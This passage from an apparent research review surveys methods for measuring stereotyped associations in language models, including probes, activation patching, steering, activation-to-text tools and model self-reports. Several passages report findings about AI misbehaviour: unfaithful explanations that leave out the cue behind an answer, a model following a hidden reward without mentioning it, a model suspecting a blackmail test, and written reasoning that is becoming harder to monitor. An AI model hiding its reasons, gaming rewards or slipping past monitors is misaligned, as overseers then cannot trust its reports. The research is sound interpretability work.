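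Even with better accuracy, there would be a more basic limit, because the persona's "true" traits were in the prompt. It named the character, described its beliefs, psychological traits and way of speaking, and included an instruction to stay in character. Wang, Wu and colleagues withheld the labels themselves, but a reader could infer them from the descriptions. A perfect score would have shown that one model can act out a description and another can work out what the description was. It would not have been evidence about what the model associates with anything when it isn't playing a role.

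### Life stories from real profiles

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026), a larger study with the same structure, shows how well such recovery can work. It started with 290 real people who had completed personality questionnaires. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores into a second-person description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-part interview about their life. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read only the interview and filled in the personality questionnaire on the person's behalf.

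The recovered scores correlated with the real ones at 0.750, averaged over six traits. When Sonnet read the description directly, without the interview, the correlation was 0.882. So most of the information in the prompt remained after it was turned into a life story, and the difference of 0.132 is an estimate of how much was lost. When people take a longer version of the same questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, their two sets of scores correlate at about 0.89.

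Wigler and colleagues also tested whether the stories merely repeated the questionnaire. No sentence closely copied a questionnaire item. Other models, given a story and five personality descriptions stripped of biographical detail, picked the right description 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Three other story-writing models, tested on all 290 people, gave average correlations of 0.69 or more. These results are much better evidence than GenPT's that long free text can contain information about traits and that a model can recover it. If a persona's traits show this clearly in a story, a researcher who finds no sign of some trait has more reason to take its absence seriously.

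But the study again recovers the prompt, and the stories are only weakly linked to the real people's behaviour. Wigler and colleagues compared ten features of the stories, such as warmth and vulnerability, with the same features in recorded conversations from 248 of the participants. Nine of the ten correlated significantly, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.27. Even these may be slightly inflated, because the model that wrote the descriptions had also received biographical facts from the conversation transcripts.

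As a control, Wigler and colleagues also collected self-reports and life stories from three models with no persona. The models shared a default profile, with honesty-humility and conscientiousness at about 5 out of 5 and emotionality close to 1. Telling a life story made this profile less extreme and raised emotionality by 1.2 to 1.7 points, so even a model's default "personality" depended on what the model was asked to write.

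Wigler and colleagues attribute the default to post-training, which rewards models for being helpful, harmless and honest. Two different scoring models distorted the profiles in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.994, and they take this as a sign that the cause lies in training that the models share. But the scoring models have had that training too. If both tend to rate any pleasant story as honest, they would agree just as closely, and the default would come partly from the scoring. Human ratings of the same stories would help separate the writing models' effect from that of the scoring models.

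## The case for measuring associations inside the model

Wigler and colleagues found that a model's default "personality" changed when it told a life story instead of filling in a questionnaire. Any measure based on text has this weakness. By the time a story exists, the request has set its genre, post-training has shaped its style, and the model may have left out or refused to write anything unflattering. A researcher can read hidden states earlier, at a middle layer while the model is processing the word "nurse", whether the model goes on to write a story, pick from a list or refuse.

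Access to hidden states also lets a researcher change them and test whether representing "nurse" makes "she" more likely, which the researcher can't determine from the model's stories alone, however many there are.

The case also gets stronger as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a concern at Anthropic that reading a model's outputs will catch fewer problems over time, because more of the processing happens without appearing in text. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey is mainly concerned with misbehaviour, but a stereotype that affects an answer without appearing in the reasoning would be just as hard to find by reading.

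This argument is limited because post-training changes the weights and can therefore change hidden states at every layer. Reading an early layer avoids only the effects of later layers. To see what post-training did, researchers still have to compare the post-trained model with the base model, which requires access to the weights of both. In practice, that means using open models or working for the developer.

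### Closeness between words

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the best-known early measure, the word-embedding association test. Word embeddings are fixed vectors, one per word, computed from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text. The test is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories.

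The researcher chooses two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word $w$ gets a score:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

The score is positive if the word lies closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The effect size compares the two sets of targets, in units of the standard deviation of the scores:

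$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researcher reshuffles the target words between the two sets many times and counts how often a difference at least as large appears. Caliskan and colleagues found that flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and that European American names were closer to them than African American names were. Psychologists had found both patterns in people.

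The test uses no prompt or sampling, so the same vectors always give the same result. Like Pan and colleagues' comparison of groups, its double subtraction cancels general tendencies. If every target word is closer to the pleasant words by the same amount, the effect size doesn't change.

In a static word embedding, each word has only one vector, whatever it means in a given sentence. If the vector for "black" is close to "unpleasant", the reason could be the way people write about Black people, phrases such as "black mood" and "black market", or both. In a modern language model, the hidden state for "black" depends on the sentence, so a researcher can try to separate these meanings. But the researcher then has to choose a sentence, a token and a layer, and the result may depend on each choice.

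### Probes, patching and steering

A linear probe is the simplest way to ask what a hidden state $h$ encodes. To detect gender, for example, it computes

$$P(\text{female} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher first collects hidden states for words with an explicit gender, such as "sister" and "uncle", and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the probe tells them apart. The next step is to apply the probe to "nurse" in a sentence with no other clue to gender. If the probability is high, and clearly higher than for "plumber", the representation of "nurse" lies towards the female side.

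*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal mechanisms, dates the heyday of probing to 2016–2019. In those years, researchers tested whether probes could read syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations, and they built a large catalogue of what networks encode. The survey adds that the presence of information in a network supports only limited conclusions.

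Activation patching is an intervention, so it can support stronger ones. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves a hidden state. Then the researcher runs a second prompt, overwrites one of its hidden states with the saved one, and measures the change in the probability of some output $B$:

$$\Delta P(B) = P_{\text{patched}}(B) - P_{\text{baseline}}(B)$$

Suppose the saved state comes from "nurse" in "The nurse put down the phone because", and the second prompt is the same sentence with "plumber" in place of "nurse". If patching in the saved state makes "she" much more likely as the next word, the hidden state for "nurse" at that layer carries something that promotes "she".

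Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is often the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of prompts, such as prompts about women and prompts about men, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a large enough $\alpha$, almost any vector will disturb the output, so a good steering experiment compares $v$ with a random vector of the same length.

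### Aligned but Blind

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) combined a behavioural test with both kinds of intervention to investigate why aligned models, which are post-trained for safe and helpful behaviour, reject racist statements but still produce stereotyped word associations. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3, an open model family from Meta. Both versions learned from the same text, so this comparison isolates the effect of post-training, unlike Chen and colleagues' comparison with GPT-2 XL.

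The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts. An implicit prompt asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An explicit prompt asked how strongly the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Other prompts used positive and negative words, or words for guilt and innocence. The researchers matched the implicit and explicit versions for length, phrasing and response format, and varied the order of the words. They also turned off random sampling of tokens.

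These results are for the largest version tested, which has 70 billion weights. Each figure is the share of answers that linked "black", or a typically Black name, with the bad option.

| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Share expected without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 49.6% | 8.13% | About 0% |
| Word matching with "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% | About 50% |
| Word matching, with the words marked as colours | not given | 93.6% | About 50% |
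| Word matching with names such as DeShawn and Jake | not given | 38.5% | About 50% |

An unbiased model would split the word-matching answers evenly, so the change from 64.1% to 91.4% means that the excess over an even split nearly tripled, from about 14 points to about 41. The base model's explicit rate of 49.6% is harder to interpret. Base models aren't trained to give opinions on an agreement scale, so the answers could have had little to do with the statement.

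Sun and colleagues propose that an aligned model has safety guardrails that activate when it represents race. An explicit question about black people and revolvers makes race obvious, so the guardrails activate. In the word-matching task, "black" and "white" could equally mean colours. If the aligned model represents them as colours, the guardrails stay inactive and the model makes the stereotyped match. This is the "blindness" in the paper's title, by analogy with people who try to avoid bias by not mentioning race.

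To test this, they turned to a much smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion weights. They gave it a question asking whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they patched in the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the word-matching prompts, one layer at a time, and recorded the probabilities again. For each answer they averaged the change over all $L$ layers:

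$$\Delta P_{\text{race}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( P^{\ell}_{\text{patched}}(\text{race}) - P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{race}) \right)$$

They did the same for colour and took the difference as a "race blind score":

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means that the patched states pushed the answer towards colour, and a negative score means that they pushed it towards race.

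| Model and type of prompt | "Black" and "white" | The same words marked as colours | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, implicit | 0.188 | 0.189 | −0.345 |
| Aligned, explicit | 0.005 | 0.096 | −0.334 |
| Base, implicit | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.038 |
| Base, explicit | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.042 |

In the word-matching task with the aligned model, the unmarked words scored 0.188 and the words marked as colours scored 0.189. Results for the two sets rose and fell together across the layers, with a correlation of 0.944. Names scored −0.345, so the method could detect race when it was present.

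The base model's scores are much less informative. Sun and colleagues take scores near zero to mean that the base model represents both race and colour. But names and words explicitly marked as colours also scored near zero in that model. A measure that barely distinguishes "DeShawn" from a colour can't show that the model represents both meanings. A simpler explanation is that base models are bad at answering multiple-choice questions, so the answer hardly depended on what the researchers patched in. The data support the claim that the aligned model represents these words as colours, but only weakly support the further claim, in the paper's subtitle, that alignment reduced its awareness of race.

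A separate comparison of the two versions gives that claim more support. Sun and colleagues used SelfIE, a tool that has a model describe its own hidden states in words, and found 74.4% fewer descriptions involving race in the aligned model than in the base model. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable such tools are.

### Injecting race

If the aligned model gives biased matches because it represents "black" as a colour, then making it represent the word as a race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues saved the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white." They then substituted these for the ordinary hidden states while the aligned 8B model did the word-matching task. The share of biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

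The effect differed between sets of words. The link with weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%, the link with negative words from 100% to 75%, and the link with guilt from 100% to 82.5%. When the researchers replaced the states in ten layers at a time, replacements in the early layers gave the largest reductions, and those after layer 18 of 32 did little or nothing.

Injecting foreign hidden states might appear to reduce bias only by confusing the model, since confusion in a two-option task pushes the result towards 50%. The weak effect in late layers counts against this, because replacing ten late layers is also a disturbance. But by that depth the model may already have passed on the relevant information from those words. Injecting states from "Color: black and white" would be a better control. If the bias stayed at about 97%, the original reduction would have to come from race in particular.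 The samples are also small, with 40 prompts behind each figure for a single set of words.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the 8B model's weights by training it on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race. This reduced the biased share of word matches to about 42%. Training only layers 1 to 20 worked as well as training all of them, but training only the later layers reduced the share only to 58.7%.

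This larger effect is less specific. The example answers did more than treat the words as racial terms. One described how biased enforcement leads Black and white employees to experience workplace policies differently. A model trained on such answers learns to talk about discrimination, which could by itself reduce stereotyped matches. Some versions also became worse at following instructions. Those with changes to the later layers or to all layers failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% before training and 3.7% when only the early layers changed.

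### Did the word task measure a racial association?

Sun and colleagues adapted their word-matching task from earlier work that treated such matches as implicit racial bias. Their results make that interpretation difficult. When they marked the words as colours, the aligned 70B model linked "black" with the bad option 93.6% of the time, about as often as without the marking. When they used names that indicate race, the model linked the Black names with the bad words only 38.5% of the time, so the white names got them more often. A test of racial association should give a strong result when race is clear and a weaker one when the words are only colours.

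The injection result supports the same conclusion. Replacing colour with race substantially reduced the bias, which should have stayed high or risen if a link between Black people and weapons had produced the matches.

The simplest reading is that the task measured associations of the English word "black", which has long had meanings to do with evil, dirt and bad luck. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these models link the colour black to negative concepts, and they leave the origin of the link for future work. They still count the matches as biased because they define a match as biased if someone reading the output could plausibly interpret it as racial. This standard is sensible for deciding whether an output is harmful, but a researcher can't use it to determine which link in the model produced the output.

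Llama 3 may still have racial associations despite these results. If the guardrail theory is right, the score for names would be low even if the model links Black people with crime, because recognising race would activate the guardrails. The 38.5% share, well below an even split, is consistent with overcorrection. The test with names may therefore suppress a racial association, and the test with "black" and "white" may pick up an association unrelated to race. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to intervene on the model to disable the guardrails while keeping the names in the prompt.

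The change of model size leaves another gap. The contrast the study was meant to explain, between low explicit and high implicit bias, comes from the 70B model. The race blind scores and the injections come from the 8B model, which didn't show the same contrast. Its explicit bias was 61.1%, higher than that of the 70B base model. Because this aligned model agrees with most of the explicit statements, it is an odd choice for studying guardrails that block them.

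The 8B results are at least consistent with the theory. On explicit prompts, the words "black" and "white" had a race blind score of 0.005, which suggests that the 8B model didn't clearly represent race there either. Training only its early layers to treat the words as racial terms cut its explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. Perhaps the 70B model recognises race in explicit questions and the 8B model doesn't, but nobody has confirmed this by computing the scores in the 70B model.

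*Aligned but Blind* is still a good argument for looking inside models. The behavioural results left open how the model interpreted "black", and patching gave a fairly direct answer. Someone with only the 91.4% figure could easily have reported it as a racial stereotype. But the tests with names and colour labels, which need no access to hidden states, had already pointed to the same answer. The internal measures were most useful for showing where in the model the distinction matters.

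### When a probe learns too much

Probes have a more basic problem than those just described for patching, because they are themselves trained. A probe that detects gender in hidden states could succeed because the model has organised its states by gender, or because the probe has memorised which words go with which label.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked on tasks such as identifying parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the words. They then compared the two accuracies:

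$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity is weak evidence about the model, since it would have learned nearly any labelling. Hewitt and Liang found that the more flexible probes then in common use had low selectivity, and that linear probes were more selective. Taking selectivity into account could change the conclusion about where the model stores something. In ELMo, an early language model, a probe on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than one on the second layer, but the second-layer probe was much more selective.

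The same check works for occupations. A researcher who trains a probe to sort jobs into "mostly women" and "mostly men" could also assign the same jobs to two random groups and train a second probe on those. If the second probe does almost as well, the first probe's success is weak evidence that gender shapes the hidden states. It also helps to test the probe on jobs that were not in its training data, because a probe that had memorised that "nurse" belongs to the first group could still do well on new sentences about nurses.

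Passing these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information. Elazar and colleagues showed this for grammar with removal experiments, and it applies equally to stereotypes. A model trained on text in which most nurses are women will probably encode that fact somewhere, just as it encodes that most nurses work in hospitals. Researchers can test whether the encoded fact affects a hiring recommendation by patching or steering, and by comparing hidden states with behaviour.

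Even simple readouts involve choices that could hide an association. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to turn a hidden state into a list of related words. Each map is an average, over many positions in many texts, of how small changes in the hidden state would affect the model's later computation. Some positions are noisy enough to corrupt this average. The new version groups similar activations, gives little weight to groups that produce poor readouts, and then filters out spurious words. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. However, the filter could also remove associations that researchers don't yet know about, because a surprising association can look like a spurious word.

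### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what the researcher has trained it to detect. Several newer tools are designed to describe a hidden state in ordinary language, which could reveal an association that nobody had thought to look for. One model, the target, processes some text. A second model, the verbaliser, receives the target's hidden states and answers a question about them or describes them. The verbaliser can be a copy of the target.

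Patchscopes and SelfIE need no training when the verbaliser, the model that puts hidden states into words, is a copy of the model being studied. They insert a hidden state at a placeholder in the verbaliser's prompt and let the verbaliser continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) instead trains the verbaliser on many pairs of questions and answers about hidden states.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tools' good results depend on the hidden states at all. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. For comparison, they gave the same model the original text and the question but no hidden states.

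| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The model given only the text matched or beat the best tool. Patchscopes did worst, even though it produced one output for each layer of the verbaliser and needed only one of them to be correct. These benchmarks therefore can't show that a tool has read anything from the target beyond the text the target was given.

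The verbaliser could be recovering the original text from the hidden states and then answering from its own knowledge. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from hidden states at layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama 3 model, which had no access to the hidden states. Llama 3 correctly answered 82% of the questions about currencies and 68% of those about which company made a product. LIT, which had access to the hidden states, scored 79% and 67%. Llama 3 did worse than LIT on the two sets of questions about athletes but matched or beat it on the other four sets.

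In their next experiment, the researchers gave the target knowledge that the verbaliser lacked by training only the target on biographies of invented people, which included each person's home country, favourite food, favourite sport and so on. In the first version, the facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by each person's name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, although it had not been trained on the biographies. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that the names no longer predicted them, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. In a third version with made-up names and facts, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

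This is a particular problem for measuring associations. In the shuffled version, the verbaliser's answers matched the original stereotyped facts better than they matched what the target had learned. Anyone who used those answers to describe the target would have attributed to it a link between names and countries that came from the verbaliser.

Li and colleagues confirmed the problem with the reverse experiment, in which they trained a verbaliser on the made-up people and left the target untrained. The target had no information about them, so a faithful tool should have scored zero. Patchscopes named the right country 24% of the time and the right board game 50% of the time.

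However, the zeros from the made-up people may overstate how badly the tools failed. In a version with at most ten possible answers per question, Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the target's hidden states. The probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time for people who weren't in its training data. The hidden states may have contained little that any tool could read, even though the target could answer questions about the people it had learned about. The shuffled and reversed experiments avoid this problem because the verbalisers gave answers that the target had no basis for.

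### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

One way to keep a verbaliser closer to the evidence is to require that its description be good enough to recreate the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with three Claude models. A verbaliser receives one hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original hidden state. The researchers train the two together to reduce the average squared error:

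$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. To report the quality of the reconstruction, they compare this error with the error from always guessing the average hidden state $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2 \right]}$$

A value of 1 would be perfect, and theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

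The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. It could also lead the descriptions to include the sort of association that Opus 4.5 attributes to language models.

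The best example of the method involves an unwanted association. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in another language. In one case, the message mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions of the hidden states referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training examples. They could check this without relying on the descriptions, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

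Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered Opus 4.6 with edited descriptions. They asked it for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. In descriptions saying that even numbers would earn a reward, they changed "reward" to "penalty". The reconstructor turned both versions into hidden states, and they added the difference to the model's own hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had a weaker effect.

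This evidence is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because editing the description's meaning changed the output in the expected direction. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the original behaviour did not appear to replicate in the public version of the model. A similar edit, meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

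A substantial share of the statements in the descriptions are also false, and that share stayed roughly constant during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text. There is usually nothing to check a claim against when it is about what the model associates with the text.

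The method can also miss things. In a safety test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test. The descriptions, taken at 50 random tokens in each response, mentioned testing less often than the responses did. Even tokens right next to the model's remark produced descriptions with no sign of it. So a description of "nurse" that doesn't mention women is weak evidence that the model lacks the link.

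Li and colleagues' criticism still applies in part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model with access to the full input would probably score well on all five of their main evaluations. Their verbaliser also starts as a copy of the target, which avoids large differences in knowledge between the two but makes it harder to tell which model a stereotype came from. If the target associates nurses with women, the verbaliser almost certainly does too, and it could write "a female nurse" when describing a hidden state that encodes only "nurse". A useful test would be to train only the target to associate nurses with men and see which gender the descriptions mention.

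Developers are already using these tools despite the open questions. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work with nearer-term benefits. Translating activations into text has been easier, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on it in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. For research on associations, these tools are best used as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in the Russian case, to suggest a link that a patching experiment or a search of the training data can then confirm or rule out.

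## The case for asking the model to explain itself

The simplest way to find out what a model associates with nurses is to ask it. Asking requires no access to the weights and no second model to put hidden states into words, and the answer could cover reasons and habits that nobody has thought to test. But the model may give a plausible guess instead of a report, as Nisbett and Wilson described people doing.

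A model's self-explanation can be about one answer, a general tendency or its internal state at that moment. Each kind is true under different conditions, so accuracy with one kind doesn't establish accuracy with the others.

| What the model reports | Example | What would make it true | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its reasons for one answer | It made the nurse a woman because the prompt mentioned a maternity ward | Without the maternity ward, the answer would have been different | Change the prompt and run it again |
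| A general tendency | It usually makes nurses women | Most nurses in its stories are women | Collect many stories and count |
| A current internal state | The concept "woman" is active while it processes "nurse" | Its hidden states encode the concept at that point | Probe the hidden states, or change them and see whether the report changes |

Even a true report may be uninformative. A model's statement that it usually writes nurses as women could be repeating what people have written about language models, and the model might produce the same statement after its developers had reversed that tendency.

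### Competing with an outsider

One safeguard is to test for privileged access by comparing the model's reports about itself with what an outsider can work out. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, say that a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

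Comşa and Shanahan had credited a model with a modest form of introspection because it wrote a sentence and then correctly judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for a factual or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. The researchers then had all four models judge the temperature used for each sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance in any condition, and the model that had written a sentence did no better than the others.

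Temperature is hard for a model to report, though. The sampling software applies it after the model has computed its scores, so no hidden state contains the setting. A model could still detect it indirectly, because at a high temperature its text contains more words to which it gave a low probability, and an outsider doesn't know those probabilities as well. The four models showed no sign of doing this, but their failure is weak evidence about whether models can report associations that their weights do contain, such as a link between nurses and women.

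### Reasons for a single answer

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is the best-known demonstration that a model's stated reasons can be wrong. The researchers planted a cue in multiple-choice prompts, for instance by making A the correct option in every worked example. The cue changed the models' answers, but their step-by-step explanations justified the new answers without mentioning the cue.

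Newer models still have this problem. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from 2025, including a study of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

These studies examine what a model mentions without being asked about the cue. A model might leave out a cue but still be able to report its influence when asked directly. In a related test, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether it would give in to pressure, such as the follow-up question "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common outcome. But GPT-4o, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama's predictions were fairly accurate, but they didn't depend on privileged access.

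Li and colleagues trained "explainer" models to explain a target model, using the results of experiments on the target. In one task, they ran the target with and without a hint, then trained an explainer to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and to what. A hint is a reason for an answer if removing it changes the answer, so the explainer was trained on whether the hint was really a reason. They also trained explainers to predict the results of activation patching, and to describe what a direction in the target's hidden states responds to, such as city names. In all three tasks, they found evidence that a model learns to explain itself better than a different model learns to explain it.

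The results for directions help show where the advantage comes from. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and each explainer received a direction as part of its input. The first score below measures how closely the explainer's descriptions matched reference descriptions. The second measures how well its descriptions of whole hidden states predicted which tokens would have hidden states pointing the same way. The explainer's training data did not include whole hidden states.

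| Explainer | Match with reference (out of 100) | Prediction from whole hidden states (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with hidden states aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |

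Two models closely related to the target explained it about as well as it explained itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did poorly until the researchers trained a mapping between its hidden states and the target's, which closed most of the gap on the first measure. The advantage therefore seems to come from hidden states in the same format, which a near copy also has.

An auditor might not care about that difference, because a near copy is easy to obtain. Two other limits matter more in practice. The reference descriptions come from other automated tools, so a high score measures agreement with those tools. The researchers also had to give the explainer the direction to describe, but someone who asks a chatbot why it made the nurse a woman gives it only the question.

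### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues found a clear self-advantage with simpler questions. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. Asking for a property prevents the model from succeeding simply by answering the prompt. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Before training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. After training on its own behaviour, it was right 49.4% of the time on sets of prompts it hadn't trained on.

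They then trained models to predict one another:

| Model whose answers are predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage holds in both directions, so a difference in general ability can't explain it. More training examples didn't remove it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

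In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

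The likely mechanism is what Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". The model could compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. It would then have privileged access to its answer, but not necessarily to why it would give that answer.

Self-simulation would also explain the failures. When asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review they would write, the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A whole story or review is too long to compute internally before replying. Self-prediction is therefore a poor substitute for having the model write the stories if a researcher wants to study the gender of fictional nurses.

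### Reporting learned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something closer to an association, namely how much weight a model gives to each factor in a decision. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth might care a great deal about ceiling height and dislike natural light. Each decision-maker picks the option with the higher total

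$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's normalised value on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without ever stating the weights. They estimated the weights each model had learned from its new choices, then asked it in separate sessions to report them.

In a second stage, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They also tested "native" weights, which the models used for characters that weren't in the training data.

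| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reported by the original model as a control | .10 | −.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Random weights, after training on reports as well | .74 | .75 |
| Native weights, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| Native weights, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

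The models never saw their own choices while reporting, and they couldn't have guessed from common sense that Macbeth dislikes natural light. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about .80, from Morris and colleagues.

The results for native weights are weaker evidence of privileged access. If a model relies on common sense to decide which cereal Jean Valjean would choose, common sense will also help it guess the weights. Training on reports could improve those guesses by teaching the model how to use the scale. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would show how much of the .70 depends on privileged access.

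Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection, even for the random weights. Training the models on choices might also have disposed them to state the right weights without inspecting how they choose. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring a decision as it happens.

### Does the report share a cause with the behaviour?

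Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models trained on the same kind of task. They separate two properties of a self-report. It is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produces the behaviour. They call it introspection only if it is both. The first property is a correlation,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}(\hat{p}, \tilde{p}),$$

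between the weights $\hat{p}$ inferred from the model's choices and the weights $\tilde{p}$ that it reports.

A model can learn preferences well before it can report them. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. Later, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, even though the model had received no training on reports. Anyone who had questioned the early version would have got a confident account of preferences that it didn't act on.

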